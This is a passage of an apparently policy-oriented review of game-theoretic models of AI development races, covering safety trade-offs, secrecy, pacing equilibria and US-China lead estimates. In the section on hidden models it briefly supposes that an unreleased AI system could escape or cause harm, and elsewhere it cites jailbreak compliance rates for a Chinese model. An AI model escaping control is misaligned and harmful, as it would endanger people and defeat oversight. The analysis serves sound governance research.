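Based on their model, Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technical approaches in which recklessness adds little speed, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Secrecy could reduce the risk in some cases, but they warn that it can also make trust harder to build.

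### When luck matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states choose their safety, and if one is ahead by d in performance (capability minus safety), its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The race's decisiveness, m, is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1, 82% when m is 5, and more than 99% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

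More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. If they learn that the gap is wide, both relax, but if it is narrow, both cut safety to try to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that.

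The paper uses cases from the Cold War to show that credible information about a rival's capabilities can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented some of that build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and pushed the United States into a race it had been neglecting.

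These cases show that information can speed up or slow down a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety. A state can build more missiles without building them carelessly, and the space race endangered few people outside the programmes.

The policy advice depends on how predictable progress is. Early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, Emery-Xu and colleagues favour credible disclosure, perhaps with shared technology or payments to persuade a weak laggard not to race. Near the end of development, they consider private knowledge safer. They cite the atomic bomb as a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast how long the work would take.

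AI may be following the same path. If developers can predict how much capability a given amount of computing power will bring, publishing exact capabilities could make a close race worse. But this result applies to states that choose once and can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can be more helpful when states can make their conduct conditional on each other's. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that react to each other over time and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

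Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the eventual loser can cause a disaster during its own tests. This seems realistic for AI, since a developer could lose control of a system without leading the race. Each state then cares less about its own precautions, because they determine only part of the total risk. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless safety reaches its maximum of 1). Inspecting only the leading developers could therefore miss much of the danger.

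### Safer technology and closer races

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how safety research could make a race more dangerous. In each of the model's many periods, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. The state may learn more between periods, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe.

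One of their examples has a leader, a laggard one step behind, and enmity of 0.3. Each state has a 25% chance per period of reaching the next level of knowledge, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Their assumptions give the following results for different risks from the most powerful version:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
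|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | About 4% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | About 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | About 11% |

Reducing the risk from 22% to 16% roughly quadruples the overall danger, because the technology becomes safe enough to tempt both states. Economists call this risk compensation. Further reductions lower the danger, but even at 10% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

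The 4% is a best case because Stafford and colleagues assume that, if there are several equilibria, the states find the safest one, which mistrustful governments might fail to do. If the states would have deployed their most powerful versions anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high, the safety research would simply have helped. Researchers who share a modest improvement should therefore ask whether it would persuade someone to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting until the improvement is large, or working first on making a less powerful version safer.

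Their other main result is that enmity and the performance of the laggard's basic technology determine whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. Here, if both factors are low enough, neither state deploys until the technology is safe. At intermediate levels, the laggard waits until it has caught up and then both states deploy a cautious version, so the close race is more dangerous. If both are high, the laggard takes the risk of deploying a version it barely understands. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then achieve the same performance with less risk.

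The two models' results differ because the laggard can gain ground in different ways. In the earlier model, its capability is fixed and it can gain ground only by giving up safety, while in the later one it can also learn. A laggard with a credible legitimate route to catching up is less likely to gamble, which gives a leader some reason not to corner a capable rival. Stafford and colleagues are cautious about deliberately helping one side. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. A laggard too weak to gamble may also become dangerous as it improves.

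### Competition between firms

Unlike the models of states, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes budgets. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows them down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry moves faster and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

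Firms also expect to gain from AGI only while their number stays below a critical level, beyond which they keep racing even though its expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, that a firm dropping out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. It doesn't show that they are sincere, since an established company could also want rules that keep out new competitors.

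The critical number also matters for limits on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It may also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for combining fewer firms with more support for each. They also find that a cautious public AI project could encourage private firms to slow down, and that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to do the same.

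Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm acting alone. In this model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Gan looks at the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The starting assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing labs cross this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one lab adopted that share, its rivals would slow down only partway, and the industry would get only part of the benefit.

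Gan separates two reasons why labs go too fast: they compete to lead the market, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Competition to lead the market accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the reasons could be removed. Making labs pay for the harm they risk would therefore leave a large part of the problem in place. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would reduce the 75% risk only to about 54%, because labs would still gain as much from going faster.

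Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability research immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is compatible with the result that two equally capable teams take no precautions, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still pull ahead by cutting safety, while Gan's labs share everything they discover and have fixed safety budgets. Real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, so they fall well short of Gan's condition.

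### What people do in a simulated race

Evolutionary models assume that players imitate what has worked for others and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating their best choice as in the models above. The Anh Han and colleagues have used evolutionary models since 2020 to study how regulation and incentives affect unsafe AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares one such model with the choices of real people.

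They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, as this table of one player's points shows:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
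| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, but could lose everything if they had chosen unsafe development. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds would have a 45% chance of losing everything.

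The experiment didn't support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, the strongest was that players copied their opponents. In their fullest analysis, players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safe development had about 80% higher odds of making an unsafe choice if the opponent had just made one.

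The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with each step ahead.

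The evolutionary model has four strategies: always choosing safe, always choosing unsafe, starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move, and starting unsafe and then copying. If players strongly favour successful strategies, always choosing unsafe does best when the maximum penalty is 10%, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%. This implies that large enough penalties could make caution the better strategy, and that early restraint could matter because rivals copy it. But in the version that best fits the participants' choices, success has very little influence on which strategy players adopt. They switch to a strategy that earns 10 points more than their own only about 52% of the time, so the model may be describing mostly noise.

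The game also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and two reckless players earned more per round than two careful ones. The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but it can't show whether they would still do so if a disaster would ruin both players.

Role-playing games capture more of the politics. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives, using cards and dice. Its developers found that the companies generally end up racing each other, and that they stress safety when talking to governments but often give it low priority internally. Because the developers also wrote the rules, the game is better at showing how a race might start than at estimating how likely one is.

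### Where the models agree

The table compares the main changes a government or company might try to bring about.

| Change | Do the models agree? | Effect on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Less enmity | Yes | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues all find that it lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged |
| Fewer developers | Mostly | Lowers it for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan; for Armstrong and colleagues, can raise it if teams know only their own capability |
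| Small leads count for less | Mostly | Usually lowers it for Emery-Xu and colleagues; makes a pause easier for Roussel and colleagues |
| One party slows down alone | Partly | Rivals slow too for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; they slow only part of the way for Gan |
| Greater fear of a shared disaster | No | Lowers it for Armstrong and colleagues; doesn't stop the race for Tan |
| Capabilities become public | No | Lowers it if luck matters a lot and raises it if small leads are decisive, for Emery-Xu and colleagues; helps sustain restraint over time for Fudenberg and Koh |
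| The laggard catches up | No | Raises it for Armstrong and colleagues when capabilities are public; can lower it for Stafford and colleagues when enmity is high |
| The technology becomes somewhat safer | Only one model tests it | Can raise or lower it for Stafford and colleagues |
| Each firm gets more resources | Only one model tests it | Can lower it with few firms and raises it with many, for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |

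Nobody has fitted any of these models to data from a real AI race. Gan's main numbers come from a scenario, and Fernández Domingos and Han fitted theirs to an online game. The percentages show how each model works and aren't forecasts. For a government, reducing enmity is the best-supported option, since it never increases the risk in the three models that vary it. Before making capabilities public or helping a laggard catch up, a government would need to judge how decisive a small lead is and how desperate the laggard has become, because misjudging either could make the race more dangerous.

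## Testing whether rivals can hold back without an enforcer

In most of the models above, each party chooses once how much safety to give up. Real developers and governments can watch each other, respond and change course, which might let them hold back without an enforcer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Whether firms need such an agreement depends on what each can do if another stops holding back.

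### Reciprocity

A trigger strategy starts by cooperating and answers a defection with punishment. The harshest version, the grim trigger, punishes forever. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that defects gains one point now and loses one in every later round. If d is what a point in the next round is worth today, restraint holds when

d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or equivalently d ≥ 1/2.

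The value of d depends on patience and on the chance of a next round. Suppose a state values the next round at 90% of this one, but sees a 50% chance that someone will have won for good by then. Its d is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it races.

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat", won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs used here, it deters defection at the same value of d as the grim trigger, but it lets a defector return to cooperation.

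Forgiveness matters because players make mistakes. Suppose two states use the grim trigger, and in each round there is a 5% chance that one wrongly concludes the other has cheated. Their restraint has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds. Two states playing tit for tat would take turns retaliating after one mistake. Axelrod later found that slightly more generous versions of tit for tat, which sometimes don't retaliate against a defection, do better when errors are possible.

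Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated race also responded more to their opponents than to their own habits. A player's last move did not reliably predict their next one once the opponent's last move and the state of the race were taken into account. Players who opened with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later, though the evidence was weaker in the fullest analysis.

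The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out two features of an AI race. A developer that speeds up its work for a month keeps the capability it gained, whereas each round of the game starts afresh. And a party that punishes cheating by racing faster endangers itself.

### A race with adjustable speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh build both features into a model of two firms. It has four parts:

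- **Speed.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a pause costs it nothing it already has.
- **The safety threshold.** This is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- **The hazard.** While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, there is some chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits permanently. This hazard stays the same or grows as the gap widens, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.
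- **Profit.** A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. With capability A and a rival at B, it earns exp(αA − βB) at each moment. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Pacing here means moving at speed g, level with the safety threshold, which carries no risk. Suppose both firms start on the threshold with equal capability, and their profits start at 1. If both pace forever, each expects a total of

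1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race and the hazard is a constant h, each expects

1 / (r − (α − β) + h).

When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

### Two cutoffs

Comparing the two totals gives the lower cutoff. Both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

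The right-hand side is the profit growth that the rivals give up by slowing down together. Each makes less progress itself but is also hurt less by the other's progress.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets no relief from its rival's progress. But it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, so it gains from a brief slowdown if h is above this cutoff.

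| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | Each firm paces if its rival will, and races if its rival won't |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | A leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did |

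The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle region exists only because each firm's progress harms the other.

When risk is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace even if they trust each other, because a perfectly enforced slowdown would still cost both of them money. Everyone else might still want a slowdown, because these firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. In practice, firms act on the risk they perceive, so a developer that underestimates it could race when an accurate estimate would have persuaded it to pace.

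Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is ahead waits while the laggard races to catch up, and the two pace together once they are level. To apply this strategy to China, the American government would have to let it catch up.

### The numbers

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

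The next table, calculated for this report from their profit formula, shows what the ability to respond adds. It gives one firm's expected profits when two equal firms each commit permanently to one speed, with a constant hazard of 0.9.

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces forever** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Firm races forever** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm expects more from racing whatever its rival does. But if each firm can see the other's speed and respond at once, the game becomes a stag hunt, because neither can get the 0.417 from racing while the other paces. If one firm speeds up, its rival does too, and the first firm expects 0.345, less than the 0.400 it expected when both were pacing.

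Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that slows down alone shows that trust still matters. The leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The leader paces until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing, their formulas give the leader about 0.370. The loss from misplaced trust is much smaller than the gain from cooperation, so by this text's calculation the leader should slow down if the chance that the rival will join is above about 17%.

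Fudenberg and Koh also test the grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either departs, and then both race forever. The threat is credible between the cutoffs because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But in this example, it does not sustain pacing at any lower hazard than the catch-up strategy does. Firms that can observe each other clearly therefore gain little from threatening to race forever, and a false alarm could commit them to a disastrous race.

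Firms can also cooperate in ways that are unsafe. If a constant hazard lies between the cutoffs and r + h is less than α, two firms can earn more by taking turns to race, with one waiting while the other races, than by pacing. Each turn takes them above the safety threshold, so an agreement that benefits both firms could still expose everyone to a disaster.

### Faster safety, patience and delay

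Faster progress on safety favours pacing because it lets firms advance more quickly without risk. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 is well above both, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If g instead falls to 0.05, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95 and the same hazard is too small to support pacing.

This is more encouraging than the finding by Stafford and colleagues that a modest safety improvement can tempt states to deploy a dangerous system. In their model, the improvement makes the most powerful version less risky to use, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the level of capability that carries no risk. Still, Fudenberg and Koh find that a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, when the hazard grows in proportion to how far capabilities exceed that risk-free level.

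Patience helps if the hazard rises as a race continues, because the worst danger then comes later and a patient firm gives it more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change either cutoff.

Firms also have to start slowing down in time. Delay makes a slowdown more necessary, but firms far above the threshold face a long and dangerous wait for safety to catch up, and may prefer to keep racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two equal firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, by this report's calculation.

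### Hidden models

A developer may have a stronger model than any it has released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that secretly races can gain ground for L units of time before its rival reacts. It ends up ahead by (1 − g)L, and the rival can't close that gap if both then race at full speed. With a constant hazard h, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of secretly racing simplifies to

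B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × exp(−aL),

where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h. Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no more than the value of pacing.

With h = 0.9, a is 2.4, b is 2.9, and pacing is worth 0.4. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives exp(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the maximum lag is about 0.61 units of time. This value and the others below are this report's own calculations.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
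|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

A firm that cheats for 0.61 units ends up 0.30 ahead, and its profits are about 36% higher than if the two were level. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, secrecy no longer matters because secret racing isn't worth the risk. Secrecy does the most damage just above the lower cutoff, where pacing is only slightly better than racing and a short head start is enough to make racing the better choice.

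The length of these units in years depends on how heavily a firm discounts future profits. At a discount rate of 30% a year, one unit would be ten years and the maximum lag about six years. But on the same scale, racing would add only about 20% a year to a firm's profits before counting its rival's progress, which is slow growth for an AI company. The calculation shows the direction of secrecy's effect, but is little help in estimating how many months of secrecy real developers could tolerate.

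The model probably understates the problem. A hidden system might help its developer build the next one, so a secret lead could grow faster than (1 − g)L. The model also treats hidden systems as harmless, but one could escape or cause harm before anyone deploys it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators based inside the company. That would help only if rivals believed the evaluators, which depends partly on technical means.

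### When nobody wants to stop first

*Racing to Ruin* uses a different model, in which a firm that stops development cannot restart it. The danger comes from developing more capable systems, so it ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the competing firms advance the technology only up to a definite limit, provided the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from going further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

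Slow news can remove that limit. While the first firm to stop waits for its rival to notice, it loses ground and still faces the risk of disaster. In a version with a constant hazard, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay before a rival notices is longer than

(h − α + β) / (rα).

In the example, where r = 0.1, h = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit on delay is 15 units of time. Racing forever makes disaster certain. A lower hazard reduces the limit, which would be 7 at h = 0.6.

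With quicker news, the firms do eventually stop, but each would rather stop second because waiting for its rival gives it a slightly better final position. Both may therefore overshoot the limit while they wait. The faster the news travels, the less a firm gains by waiting.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose each firm thinks its rival might be reckless and never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, the firms could either stop together at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

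Better monitoring can make matters worse at middling levels of trust. Two firms could agree to stop on the same day, but if news travels quickly, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If both do this, neither stops. In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. Stopping together breaks down once the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, because the rival will then follow soon enough. Between those two delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

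An 8% chance is enough here only because the hazard is enormous, so it doesn't indicate how much trust Washington and Beijing would need. But the mechanism is plausible and gives governments a reason to decide in advance how each will respond when it sees the other stop, instead of relying on monitoring alone.

### The suicide region

Tan's preemption model of December 2025, introduced earlier, points the other way. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it works safely, D the cost of ruin to each player, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

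- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), but it is profitable in itself only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). The suicide region lies between these two values.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0. Each player would rather deploy first than second once V exceeds 12.5, but deploying first yields an expected gain only when V exceeds 62.5. At V = 40, the first to deploy expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40, so each tries to deploy first despite the expected loss. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5.

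The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can wait because a rival that sees them waiting may wait too.

A developer's confidence in its own safety work makes the rush worse. Suppose a developer thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D = 200, that difference is worth 20 to it, more than the cost of deployment. It would rather deploy a system with no economic value than let the rival go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It could affect any company that joined the race because it thought it was the most responsible competitor.

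The models also differ on whether the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it never does, so a firm that cheats always has future profits to lose, while in Tan's it ends when someone deploys AGI. This creates the same problem as a known last round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player will race in the last round because nobody can punish it afterwards. Since players will race in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter them in the round before, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about which round is last can prevent this, but it works less well as the end seems to get closer.

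Tan expects monitoring to follow the same pattern. A leader can be careful while monitoring shows that its rival is years from AGI, but once the rival is shown to be close, the player that is behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan therefore doubts that voluntary pauses can work unless the loser gets part of the prize. In the example above, the loser would need about 44% of it for players to wait as long as is best for them combined. Roussel and colleagues model a game that is played only once, but they similarly expect that in a longer game a pause would be rational only until more safety was worth less than pre-empting the rival.

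Commercial competition today looks closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each better AI system brings in more revenue and none has ended the contest. Competition between two governments that both expected a decisive military advantage would look more like Tan's model. Reciprocal restraint is therefore easier to establish early, before either side believes it is in the last round.

### How far the assumptions hold

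All of these models have two players, and most make them identical. If the players differ, whether both hold back depends on the less willing one. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example gained more from its own progress, with α = 2.5 instead of 2. Its lower cutoff would be 0.75, so at a hazard of 0.6 it would prefer a joint race, even if its rival were willing to pace. The more willing firm would have to offer it something or make racing less attractive.

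Adding players need not destroy restraint if they can all see one another. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their limit on the race still holds with several firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and respond. But trusting every rival gets harder as their number grows. If a developer gives each of five rivals an independent 90% chance of responding sensibly, the chance that all five will is only 59%. Tan's cancellation, by contrast, works with any number of players.

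The assumption that rivals can observe speed is the hardest to defend. Even in the version with a lag, firms eventually learn exactly how capable their rivals are. Real observers would have to infer progress from incomplete evidence. They might mistake an efficient new training method for cheating, or miss a secret programme. The models also cap a firm's speed at the same level after a pause as before it, although computing power bought during the pause could allow a sudden jump.

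The assumption that a disaster would hurt everyone is reasonable for loss of control, since a system nobody could stop would threaten every country. It fits misuse less well, because a terrorist attack might hit one country and spare its rival. A firm that expected to escape half of all disasters would treat a hazard of 0.9 as 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff in the example, so it would race. A government that thinks an AI disaster would mainly hurt someone else has the same incentive to race, however well it can monitor its rival.

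## How much time a lead or a joint pause buys

A government that wants a less dangerous race can try to get well ahead of its rival and then negotiate from strength, or it can seek an agreement while the two are still close. The choice depends partly on how long a leader could pause before its rival caught up, and on how long each side in a joint pause would have to react if the other began to cheat.

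### The case for winning first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should build a lead over China and keep it. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls on chips and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had already called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that policy could control.

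Part of the argument is about safety, because Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to lead companies to release models without prudent testing and governments to avoid regulating AI. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that close races are more dangerous when capabilities are public. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large advantage.

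The paper also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The evidence is a good reason to care who leads, although Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

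By September, Anthropic's chief executive also wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Amodei also argued democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If that lead is less than a year, democracies can't gain the time he wants unless Chinese projects slow down too.

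### How large the lead is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model had first matched its score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier.

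Other measures give somewhat different gaps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier found that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored higher on another index than every American model except Claude Opus 5.5.

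All of these figures compare released models. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger. Chinese labs may have them too, since Anthropic notes that these labs increasingly keep their best models private. Still, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be at least four times the one Raschka measured.

Parrack (2026) thinks months are the wrong measure of a lead in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might let the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. If so, it could slow down, let its lead shrink and still match its rival using a fraction of its computing power. But Parrack warns that China could erase the lead overnight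 by stealing or distilling American models.

### Why a large lead might not bring safety

Critics of the lead-first strategy think it could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. This is the commitment problem described earlier, and a bigger lead could make it worse.

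Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, but assumes when discussing China that AI will obey governments. Amadori argued on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 that a coalition of democracies racing for the lead would still have to cut corners. Amodei's September plan partly answers this objection, because it would use the lead to allow more time for safety work. But a country that uses up its lead this way no longer has it when it negotiates.

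### How long a leader could stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how quickly a follower catches up with a leader that has halted. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a, and through diffusion, which includes copying and learning from published work, it closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, its speed is

a + δG.

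Diffusion is fastest when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Let G₀ be the gap when the leader halts, and let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. If the follower's research speed is constant, it catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months.

The ordinary lead is the time the follower would need to close the gap if it kept its initial speed, or G₀/(a + δG₀). Because the follower slows as the gap narrows, a halted leader stays in front for longer than its ordinary lead. With a six-month lead and u = 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, and the follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six.

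The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the six-month lead, from the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculates how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the full calibration, where research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly. If it were about right but the lead were only three months, as it is by Raschka's measure, the simple formula implies that the follower would take about six months to catch up with a halted leader.

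A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, this takes only about 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap would shrink almost to nothing, leaving the leader no time to react to a surprise.

### Widening the lead with export controls

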